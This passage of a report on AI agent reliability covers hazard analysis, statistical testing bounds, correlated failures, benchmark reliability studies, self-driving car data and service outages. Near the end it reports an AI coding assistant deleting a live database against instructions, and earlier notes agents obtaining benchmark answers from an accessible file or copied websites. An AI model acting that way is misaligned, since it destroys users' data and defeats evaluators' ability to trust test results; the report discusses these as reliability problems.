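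The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. Ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and Potts and colleagues applied the same method to the two lists. They estimated about 190 risks in total. The workshops had found about 110 different risks between them, so both missed about 80. The calculation assumes that the two searches were independent and all risks were equally easy to find. Obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low. It would be too high if the groups' methods directed their attention to different things.

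Some gaps arose because the process map covered only the clinic. Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose where patients moved between services. An airline that maps only its own software could similarly overlook what happens when a bank rejects a refund.

Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' FMEAs with incidents that staff had reported. Of 22 incidents, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The numbers are small, but an FMEA of the refund agent could miss the equivalent failure, a request that the agent never answers.

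Published lists of AI risks can help identify possible failures, though Ziosi and colleagues warn that the lists may seem more complete than they are. They also note that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attracted publicity.

Tetteh and colleagues' software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and a language model must either fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This makes the analysis complete only for what is in the system diagram, so a command missing from the diagram gets no entry.

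Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods with evidence from past incidents. The airline could have two teams list possible failures separately and treat a small overlap between the lists as a warning that many failures remain undiscovered. In its assurance case, it should claim only that named people searched a stated part of the system using stated methods. It should also arrange to update the list of possible failures when failures occur in use.

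### Can language models do the analysis?

These methods take a lot of expert time, so engineers have begun to use language models for some of the work. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of an industrial plant and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, the gap between the two scores suggests that no hazard analysis should be judged by how closely it resembles a good one.

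*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of nine newer models, using a sample of 1,000 from 3,000 expert analyses of cars that accelerate or apply torque unintentionally. The models had to describe the hazard and then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the driving situation occurs and how easily people could avoid the harm. A table in the car industry's safety standard converts these ratings into a required safety level.

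The models were good at naming the people at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1. They were poor at assigning safety levels, where the best score was 0.261 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. Wu and colleagues call the hazard descriptions plausible, but no model scored above 0.200 for matching the experts' chain of cause and effect.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made one dangerous error more common. They rated 41.0% of the hazards that needed a special safety level as needing none, up from 14.9%. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of the ratings.

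Both studies treat the experts' analysis as the right answer. Given how little the two clinic workshops agreed, a model could lose marks for identifying a real hazard that the experts had missed.

How well language models perform STPA depends on how much of the work they do alone. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini do whole analyses and found that neither considered the system as a whole. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, reported high accuracy when models completed tasks within analyses that engineers had built. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with human experts on an emergency braking system and an electricity management system. They found that ChatGPT was inadequate alone but possibly better than the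 experts when people carefully designed the collaboration.

Siddique worries that people who review an AI-drafted hazard list may spend their time checking the hazards on it and stop looking for others, or may doubt a hazard they noticed because it isn't on the list. Siddique's estimate that checking would take 60% to 70% of their effort is a guess, and the argument rests on a mathematical model, without an experiment on safety teams. Even so, the airline's team should write its own list first and only then ask a language model what is missing, since this precaution takes little effort.

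## How low a failure rate can testing establish?

Once a team has listed the failures that matter, it needs to know how often they happen. A few months of testing can give a reasonable answer for the airline's target of one serious error in 10,000 requests, but no feasible amount of testing can establish failure rates as low as those aircraft makers have to aim for. This limit follows from simple mathematics, and even that depends on assumptions that AI systems often break.

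### Measures of reliability

The *reliability function*, R(t), is the probability that a system runs for a time t without failing. The *failure rate*, λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. If the failure rate is constant, then

R(t) = e^(−λt)

and the *mean time between failures* is 1/λ. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) propose using both measures for AI systems. For a system that handles separate requests, engineers replace time with the number of requests, n, and the failure rate with the probability of failure on each request, p:

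R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

An agent that exactly met the airline's target would average 10,000 requests between serious errors. By this formula, it would have about a 5% chance of handling three months of requests (30,000) without a serious error.

Software failures can be given a probability even though software doesn't wear out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, explains that a program is either right or wrong on a given input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. An AI agent adds another source of chance because it can answer the same request differently each time. The formula still works because p can cover both sources.

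### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the airline tests n requests and finds no serious errors. If the true probability of an error is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than p, the airline needs enough tests that an agent with exactly that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

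For p = 0.0001, the agent must handle 29,956 test requests without a serious error. When p is small, 3/p is a good approximation, which engineers call the rule of three. If the testers find one serious error, the number of requests needed rises to about 47,400, and if they find two, it rises to about 63,000. The airline should set its test plan before testing starts, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good will pass a bad agent more than 5% of the time.

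*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means the chance of seeing no failures would be 5% at most if the failure rate were above the limit. This does not mean the agent has a 95% chance of meeting the target.

Agents that are better than the target can also fail the test. An agent that made one serious error in 20,000 requests, half the target rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 requests without an error. Even an agent with a tenth of the target rate would fail about one time in four. To be likely to pass, an airline therefore needs an agent much better than the target.

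Someone must also check the answers, which would take about 1,500 hours for 29,956 requests at three minutes each. If the checkers noticed only 80% of serious errors, the airline would need about 37,400 clean results to support the same claim. Testing the risk manager's separate target for disclosures, one in 120,000 requests, would take about 359,500 requests, or three years of traffic.

### Where testing runs out

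Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would have a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

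They call any system that fails more than once in 1,000 hours a low-reliability system. The refund agent would be in this class even if it met its target, since one serious error a month is about one in 730 hours. The airline can test its claim because it claims only this low level of reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different route. They ask what someone with no prior knowledge of a system should believe after watching it run for a time t₀ without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

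t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. An observer can expect another billion hours of operation only after seeing a billion hours without failure.

Repairing faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault they found. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program to the aircraft requirement, and found that the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take 340,000 years to appear.

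In both papers, the obstacle is a shortage of evidence, which better statistics cannot fix. One response is to rely less on software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a guideline from the British nuclear industry that safety analysts should never assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, however good the software seems. Separate protective systems must provide any reliability needed beyond that. The limit happens to equal the airline's target.

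Kalra and Paddock applied the problem to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to an account of the study in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The zero-failure formula gives the same number. Some of the other comparisons in the report would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of 2016 would need tens or hundreds of years, so test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale. The argument is weaker once cars are in commercial service, because those miles also count towards the total, but the public then bears the risk.

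### Adding a modest prior argument

The zero-failure bound uses only the agent's test results. *Bayesian inference* can also include what else the airline knows about the agent. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But few people can honestly supply a complete prior. An engineer may have grounds to say "I am 80% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000" but none for dividing the other 20% among the higher rates.

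*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the partial statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit the statement. Beliefs that nobody has defended therefore cannot make the result more favourable.

Suppose the airline is 80% confident, before testing, that the agent makes no more than one serious error in 100,000 requests. Its grounds might be the payment check, the limit on which bookings the agent can open, and the record of a similar agent. It wants to claim no more than one error in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at exactly one in 100,000, the worst rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above one in 10,000, where the agent misses the target but is most likely to pass the tests. After n requests without a serious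 error, the airline's confidence in its claim is at least

0.8 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.8 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.2 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 17,300 requests. The result depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Prior confidence in one error in 100,000 | Error-free requests needed for 95% confidence in one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | about 17,300 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
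| 95% | none |

At 80%, the airline saves more than a month of live traffic. At 50%, it needs more requests than under the zero-failure bound, although the comparison is loose because the two kinds of confidence mean different things. In the last row, the airline starts out 95% confident of the stricter rate, so it has already assumed what it set out to show. A reviewer should focus on its grounds for that belief.

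The gain is larger where testing is more expensive. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could reduce the test mileage for self-driving cars to a feasible level if assessors already had fairly high confidence in the cars. But Littlewood and Strigini's objection still applies. In one of their examples, the system needs a median time to failure of a million hours and the testers have only a thousand hours for testing, so the assessor has to believe almost from the start that the system meets the requirement.

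Later work has made the method more practical. The 2020 paper extended it to tests in which some failures occur, which matters for cars because a large fleet will have some crashes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a scheme by Bishop and colleagues. The operator starts with a small deployment, which requires only a short record of safe operation, and uses the evidence from each stage to justify the next. The airline could start by giving the agent a few hundred requests a month.

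Salako and Muhammad also studied logs that record failures without their type. Their example is a self-driving car's monitor, which decides whether to intervene. False alarms and missed dangers are both failures, and such a log may count them together. They found that even assessors who try to use these logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The airline should therefore record whether each serious error was a wrong payment or a disclosure, because it cannot reliably tell them apart later.

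### Assumptions that AI strains

Safety engineers have traditionally relied on predictable behaviour and a well-defined operating context. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) argue that AI systems in open environments offer neither. The statistics above require somewhat less, but they still assume that the tests resemble real use, that the results are independent and that the system does not change.

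The mix of test requests should match the *operational profile*, which is the frequency of each kind of input in real use. Suppose the agent makes one serious error in 100,000 ordinary requests but one in 500 requests about group bookings. If group bookings make up 1% of the tests, the overall error rate is about one in 33,000, well within the target. If a travel agency then starts using the service and group bookings rise to 10% of the traffic, the rate becomes about one in 4,800, and the agent misses the target even though it hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another. For an agent that accepts free text, even deciding which kinds of request to count is difficult.

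Test results are not independent when the tests resemble each other. After a storm, hundreds of passengers may ask for a refund on the same cancelled flight, and an agent that handles one of these requests correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. In an extreme case, the 29,956 test requests might consist of about 3,000 different requests, each in ten near-identical versions that succeed or fail together. The tests would then support only the weaker claim of one error in 1,000 requests. Salako and Muhammad call independence "only approximate, at best" for a monitor that makes one decision after another on the same journey.

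*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference with a model in which the chance of failure may be different just after a failure. An assessor can state how likely it is that failures cluster, then check whether the reliability claim still holds.

Finally, all the tests must be run on the same system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* makes this a condition of using test results at all. If the supplier replaced the model every two months, the refund agent could not meet this condition on live traffic, because the zero-failure test takes three months. Even a small repair changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix could make a program worse by any amount, and that gaining confidence in a fix requires running the program for a long time afterwards.

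### Accelerated testing

Engineers who cannot wait for a system to fail try to make it fail sooner. Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this with AI: running the system more often, giving it harder inputs, and putting it in harsher conditions, such as bad weather or faulty tools.

The first works well for systems that are idle much of the time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and testers could run each test in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to show that it met even the aircraft requirement. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time. The refund agent receives a request about every four minutes, and the airline can run many copies at once on recorded requests with a dummy payment tool, so it could probably finish 29,956 requests in a day. Most of the effort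 would go into checking the answers and finding enough realistic requests.

Each test on a harder input provides more information, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience* (2024), Faddi, da Mata and colleagues tested an image classifier under attack. They trained it on part of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, then altered 10,000 other images using two methods that calculate which small pixel changes will most mislead the classifier. They varied the strength of the changes from 0 to 1. They mixed altered and clean images, recorded the classifier's mistakes, retrained it on the mixture and repeated the cycle, for example 30 times. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which presents a public collection of AI reliability data, describes this procedure.

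Faddi and colleagues fitted software reliability models to the classifier's errors. Models that included the test conditions followed the errors more accurately than those that used only error counts. Pan and colleagues, who treat the experiment as an accelerated test, list attack strength, the mix of attacks and the learning rate among these conditions. They also note that accuracy could fall and then recover during retraining. An engineer could use a record of these errors to compare training methods or to see how quickly a classifier recovers from a new attack.

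Adversarial testing does not give a failure rate for normal use. To calculate one, the engineer would need to know how often attacks of each strength occur, and attackers decide that. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar problem with ordinary software. A mechanical engineer can test a part under an excessive load and infer that it will last under a normal one, but software often has no clear equivalent of load.

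The conversion is possible when the difficult inputs are a known share of real use. If group bookings make up 1% of requests, the airline can test 3,000 of them separately. If it finds no serious errors, it can claim with 95% confidence that the serious error rate on group bookings is at most about one in 1,000, so they add at most about one serious error per 100,000 requests overall. Collecting 3,000 group bookings from ordinary traffic would take about 300,000 requests. The calculation holds only while group bookings remain at 1% of requests.

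### Why failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Another way to reach a low failure rate is to combine several imperfect systems. Suppose the airline has two AI agents check each refund, and each misses 1% of errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss the same one only 0.01% of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But if half of each agent's misses coincide with the other's, both agents miss 0.5% of errors, 50 times as many as if their misses were independent. The second agent then only halves the number of missed errors.

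A *common-cause failure* occurs when several components fail together for the same reason. The cause can be something the components share, like the booking record that made both the refund agent and its payment check fail in the fault tree. It can also be the difficulty of the task. Suppose 10% of errors are hard to spot, and each of two agents misses one in ten of the hard errors and none of the easy ones. Each agent then misses 1% of all errors. Even if the agents miss hard errors independently of each other, they both miss the same 0.1% of all errors, ten times the 0.01% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. Littlewood and Strigini use this argument to explain why separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

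Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Each version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

AI agents that share a model can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports results from 18,000 simulated retail and financial tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. Fixed rules in code, rather than another AI model, checked each agent's work. When both agents used the same small language model, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If these failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed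 on 36.3%. Both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did.

Some of this could have come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second's job harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller tests where the agents worked separately. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap, to 74% with a model from the same company and 79% with one from another. The first figure is lower partly because that model was weaker and often failed when the first agent succeeded. After allowing for this, they found no consistent benefit from changing company as well as model.

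These agents failed far more often than would be acceptable in a refund checker, so the 90% figure may not apply to agents that miss 1% of errors. The direction of the effect is still a good reason not to count a second copy of the refund agent's model as an independent check. A conventional program that compares the payment with the fare is likely to fail for different reasons than the agent, as long as the fare record is right.

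When a task needs every component to succeed, multiplication instead underestimates reliability. In the same-model tests, multiplying the two success rates predicts that both agents would succeed on 38% of tasks, but both succeeded on 60% because their failures fell on the same tasks. When failures tend to coincide like this, multiplying rates gives a cautious estimate for a chain of steps but dangerously overstates the reliability of a backup.

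Errors can also spread from one component to the next. Pan and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Fenglian Pan and others of the perception system in a self-driving car. The researchers used a simulator to insert errors into the modules that detect objects in two dimensions, detect them in three dimensions and locate the car. Their model gives each module a failure rate with two parts:

failure rate of a module = its own baseline rate + the rate triggered by earlier errors in other modules

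This model fitted the errors better than models that treated each module separately. It also helps engineers decide what to fix, because a module with a low baseline rate and a high triggered rate needs protection from its neighbours' errors more than it needs repair. Because the errors were artificial, the study is better evidence of how errors spread than of how often they occur on the road.

Without assuming that components fail independently, an engineer can still calculate a guaranteed minimum for how often they all succeed from their separate success rates, but it may be too low to be useful. For four components that each succeed 75% of the time, the minimum is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on this by measuring how often components succeed together. In a test with four agents, all four succeeded on 53% of tasks. The guaranteed minimum was 25% using data on single agents and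 pairs, and 41% after adding data on groups of three.

Testing cannot easily show that programs fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, yet joint failures would be about 1,000 times as common as independence implies. The safest course is to test the combination as a single system, so the zero-failure bound applies again. To claim with 95% confidence that its two checking agents together miss no more than one error in 10,000, the airline would have to show them 29,956 refunds that contain errors, and no error could get past both agents.

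## How reliable have AI systems proved in tests and in use?

Nobody knows the real-world failure rate of a typical AI agent. Pan and colleagues found no public record that lists agents' failures alongside how much people used the agents. The published evidence comes mainly from benchmark tests, self-driving cars, AI companies' status pages and collections of incidents, and what counts as a failure differs between them.

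### Repeated tests of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including airline refunds and cancellations, so it is close to the refund agent's work. Other researchers found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

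Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where the model allowed it, but results still varied because of factors such as server load and rounding. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats (such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00"), and with faults injected into the tools with 20% probability. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the record for broken rules.

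These runs supplied twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and cost across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How many tasks involve a violation, and how severe the violations are |

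*Calibration* measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. *Discrimination* measures whether it is more confident about the tasks it gets right than those it gets wrong.

### Why a 90% success rate can mean 59%

Most benchmarks report average accuracy from a single run, which can hide large differences between agents. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

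A second agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%. It also has 90% accuracy, but it completes 90% of the tasks five times in a row. The second agent would be much easier to manage, because the airline could identify the kinds of request that fail and send them to staff, whereas any request might fail with the first agent.

The outcome consistency score described earlier, (2p − 1)², gives the first agent 0.64 and the second 1. However, five runs give only a rough estimate of this score. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because chance alone produces some lopsided results.

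### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy improved greatly over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's narrower set of actions makes consistent behaviour easier.

The study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the scores. The least accurate agent has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.69, and the most accurate has 80.0% and 0.85. Reliability differs less than accuracy between the two, but the raw scores overstate the contrast. Many agents already score close to 1 for robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, so the total has little room to rise. Relative to the least accurate agent, the most accurate one closes about three quarters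 of the gap to perfect accuracy and about half of the gap to a perfect reliability score.

The separate dimensions are more informative than the total. Calibration has improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scores only 0.54 for discrimination; guessing would score 0.5. If the airline used this agent's confidence to decide which requests to pass to staff, it would do little better than choosing at random.

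Agents remain inconsistent from run to run. They tend to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, and their costs vary widely. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Most agents cope well with tool faults, but some fail when a user rewords a request. This is worrying for an airline, for example, because it can repair its tools but can't control how passengers write.

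Recent models break fewer rules, and most violations are not severe, but the most common violation on τ-bench is a wrong charge or refund. The best compliance score on the dashboard is 0.99, which means that about one task in 100 has a violation. This is not directly comparable with the airline's target of one in 10,000, because the dashboard counts minor violations and the airline counts only serious errors. Still, it suggests that a good model alone would not meet the target.

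Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They are responding to the objection that reliability will improve on its own as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. They accept this for a perfect agent, but note that current agents are far from perfect. Their response seems right as long as agents still make mistakes.

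### How far can the results be trusted?

The study covers only two benchmarks, and the part closest to the refund agent has just 26 tasks, or 130 runs at five per task. Even if an agent got every run right and the runs were independent, the zero-failure bound would still allow a failure rate of up to about one in 43 runs.

Rabanser and colleagues also used a single *scaffold* for each benchmark. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and controls its steps, and changing it can greatly affect results. According to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a separate set of agent tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on a benchmark called CORE-Bench with a different scaffold. After also correcting some grading errors, the researchers declared the benchmark solved. The reliability scores therefore describe a model and scaffold together.

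The safety scores depend on an AI judge, GPT-4o, which can make mistakes and is older than most of the models it judged. Human reviewers would need to check a sample of its decisions before anyone used the scores to approve an agent.

Four readers reported an error in the study's preprint. The formula for consistency gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. The final version uses the corrected formula. The researchers also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers from a file they had access to or from websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. They blocked access to both sources for the final version.

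In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three were more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. Their developers have all released newer models since then, so the scores do not show how reliable the best current agents are.

Finally, the metrics are not failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues say that the classical definition of reliability does not yet fit agents, which have no agreed definition of failure, no known mix of inputs and no fixed operating conditions. They offer their metrics as a practical substitute until engineers settle these matters. The airline could use such tests to choose between agents and find weaknesses, but it would still have to measure its own error rate.

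### Self-driving cars in California

Field records are better for self-driving cars because companies that test them in California have to report their mileage and their *disengagements*, the occasions when a car leaves self-driving mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies' cars between December 2017 and November 2019. The data are too old to be much use for judging today's cars, but they show how much an analyst's choices can affect an apparent trend.

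For each company, the model assumes

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven that month × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate and β is the trend. If β is negative, the company's cars disengage less often per mile as time passes. The table gives the results, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published estimates:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
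|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox's cars drove about 98,000 miles, and their rate was seven times Waymo's.

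Mileage alone does not settle whether Waymo improved. A standard Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently at the expected rate, estimates Waymo's β as −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011. The estimate is almost two standard errors below zero, which would be weak evidence of improvement if the variance of the monthly disengagement counts equaled their mean, as the model also assumes. In Waymo's data, the variance was about twice the mean. This *overdispersion* can arise when disengagements cluster, or when a company changes its routes or fleet.

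Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation by multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03, the measured overdispersion. This raised the standard error to 0.016, which left the estimate only 1.3 standard errors below zero, so the apparent improvement could easily have been chance. Cruise and Pony AI still showed clear improvement after the same correction.

Waymo's cars may still have improved, since the interval includes a fall of 5% a month. Cruise's and Pony AI's cars may not have become safer, because a company's rate can also fall when it tests on easier roads or when its test drivers become more willing to let the car continue. The airline would face the same problem if it counted how often its agent passed a request to staff. A fall in that number might mean that the agent had become more capable, or that it no longer asked for help when it should.

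### Crashes compared with human drivers

Crashes are a better measure of safety than disengagements because they are the harm itself, and driverless cars have now travelled far enough for researchers to compare some of their crash rates with those of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities on similar types of road in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their study covered 56.7 million miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025.

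Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, that set off an airbag or that caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

This is much stronger evidence than a disengagement rate, though the researchers worked for Waymo and the company supplied the mileage. The crash data came from reports that US law requires companies to file, so outsiders can check them. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and the study covers only about a fifth of that distance. The results apply only to Waymo's cars in the places where they drove.

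### How often do AI services go down?

AI companies publish status pages that list interruptions to their services. Mishra and colleagues used OpenAI's page for May to October 2024 to calculate the mean time between failures. They counted 17 ChatGPT failures in about 173 days, or about one every ten days. (Their table gives the failure rate as 9.8 per day, but this must be per 100 days.) Spikes in demand caused seven of the 17.

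ChatGPT's mean time between failures depends on which failures are counted. Mishra and colleagues counted only software failures and listed nine others under computing infrastructure. Including those nine would reduce the mean to less than seven days.

A larger study by Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, covered eight services from three companies, with data up to August 2024. Claude went longer between incidents on average (4.8 days, compared with 4.0 for ChatGPT), but its median gap was shorter (1.7 days, compared with 2.0). The order differs because averages give more weight to long quiet periods. Customers comparing suppliers should therefore look at the whole distribution of gaps and at how long each interruption lasts.

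Surfing Complexity's *Grow fast and overload things* (2026), a blog post on software reliability, gives ChatGPT's availability as 98.86%, citing OpenAI's status page in March 2026. This equals about eight hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Of the OpenAI and Anthropic services listed, only the video service Sora reached 99.9%.

These percentages can understate the downtime a user experiences. Chu and colleagues explain that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 of a minute of downtime. If the outage affected the refund agent, the airline would lose the whole minute.

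The airline could use a second company's model as a backup. Chu and colleagues recommend this because they found no correlation between outages at different companies, whereas services from the same company often went down on the same day. By their counts, however, ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days (24%) when Claude had one, compared with about 11% of all days in ChatGPT's record. The numbers are small and the periods differ, but the airline should check what the two suppliers share before relying on one as a backup for the other.

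### A working service can give wrong answers

Status pages measure whether a service is available, not whether its answers are right. If the refund agent applied an outdated fare rule all day, it would pay hundreds of passengers the wrong amount while the supplier's status page showed no problem. An outage would delay refunds but wouldn't cause wrong payments.

Studies of outages from inside the companies have the same limit. They help engineers who keep services running, but show almost nothing about how often a model makes a mistake. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 serious incidents in services that run language models as failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, or operations, with no category for wrong answers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure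 was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services.

Rabanser and colleagues leave availability out of their metrics because it depends more on the servers than on the agent. The airline needs to measure both availability and how well the agent handles requests, and should report them separately. A combined "reliability" of 99% might mean that the agent was unavailable for seven hours a month, or that it mishandled 100 requests.

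### The missing denominator

Many collections of AI incidents record failures but not how much the systems were used, so they cannot give failure rates. Suppose a public database lists 12 wrong refunds by one company's agent and 3 by another's. If the first agent handled 12 million requests and the second handled 300,000, the second agent's rate of reported errors was ten times as high.

The same problem makes trends hard to interpret. Chu and colleagues show that ChatGPT's monthly incidents increased, but visits to its website also grew dramatically, so incidents per visit may not have risen. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that US users of AI services submitted 3.7 million problems to the website Downdetector between January 2025 and April 2026. We can't calculate a failure rate from that total without knowing how often people used the services. A better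 measure is the number of days when a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. The analysts counted 6 such days across four services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. This is good evidence that disruption became more frequent, though it still depends on users' willingness to report problems.

The right denominator for a failure rate depends on the type of failure. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) argues that for an algorithm, the number of times a system calls it is usually a better measure of exposure than calendar time. For an outage, calendar time makes more sense, because a customer wants to know how much of the month the service will be down.

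A single case in an incident collection can still show that a failure is possible, and many cases can reveal common causes. The same 2021 paper used 72 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, to identify recurring causes. A count of incidents can also give a minimum failure rate if the system's maximum possible use is known, because unreported failures would only raise the rate.

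Rabanser and colleagues ask which tests might have warned of past incidents. In one case, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that rewording the instruction in tests might have shown that the assistant did not follow it dependably. This is plausible but relies on hindsight, because they did not run the test on that assistant before it failed.

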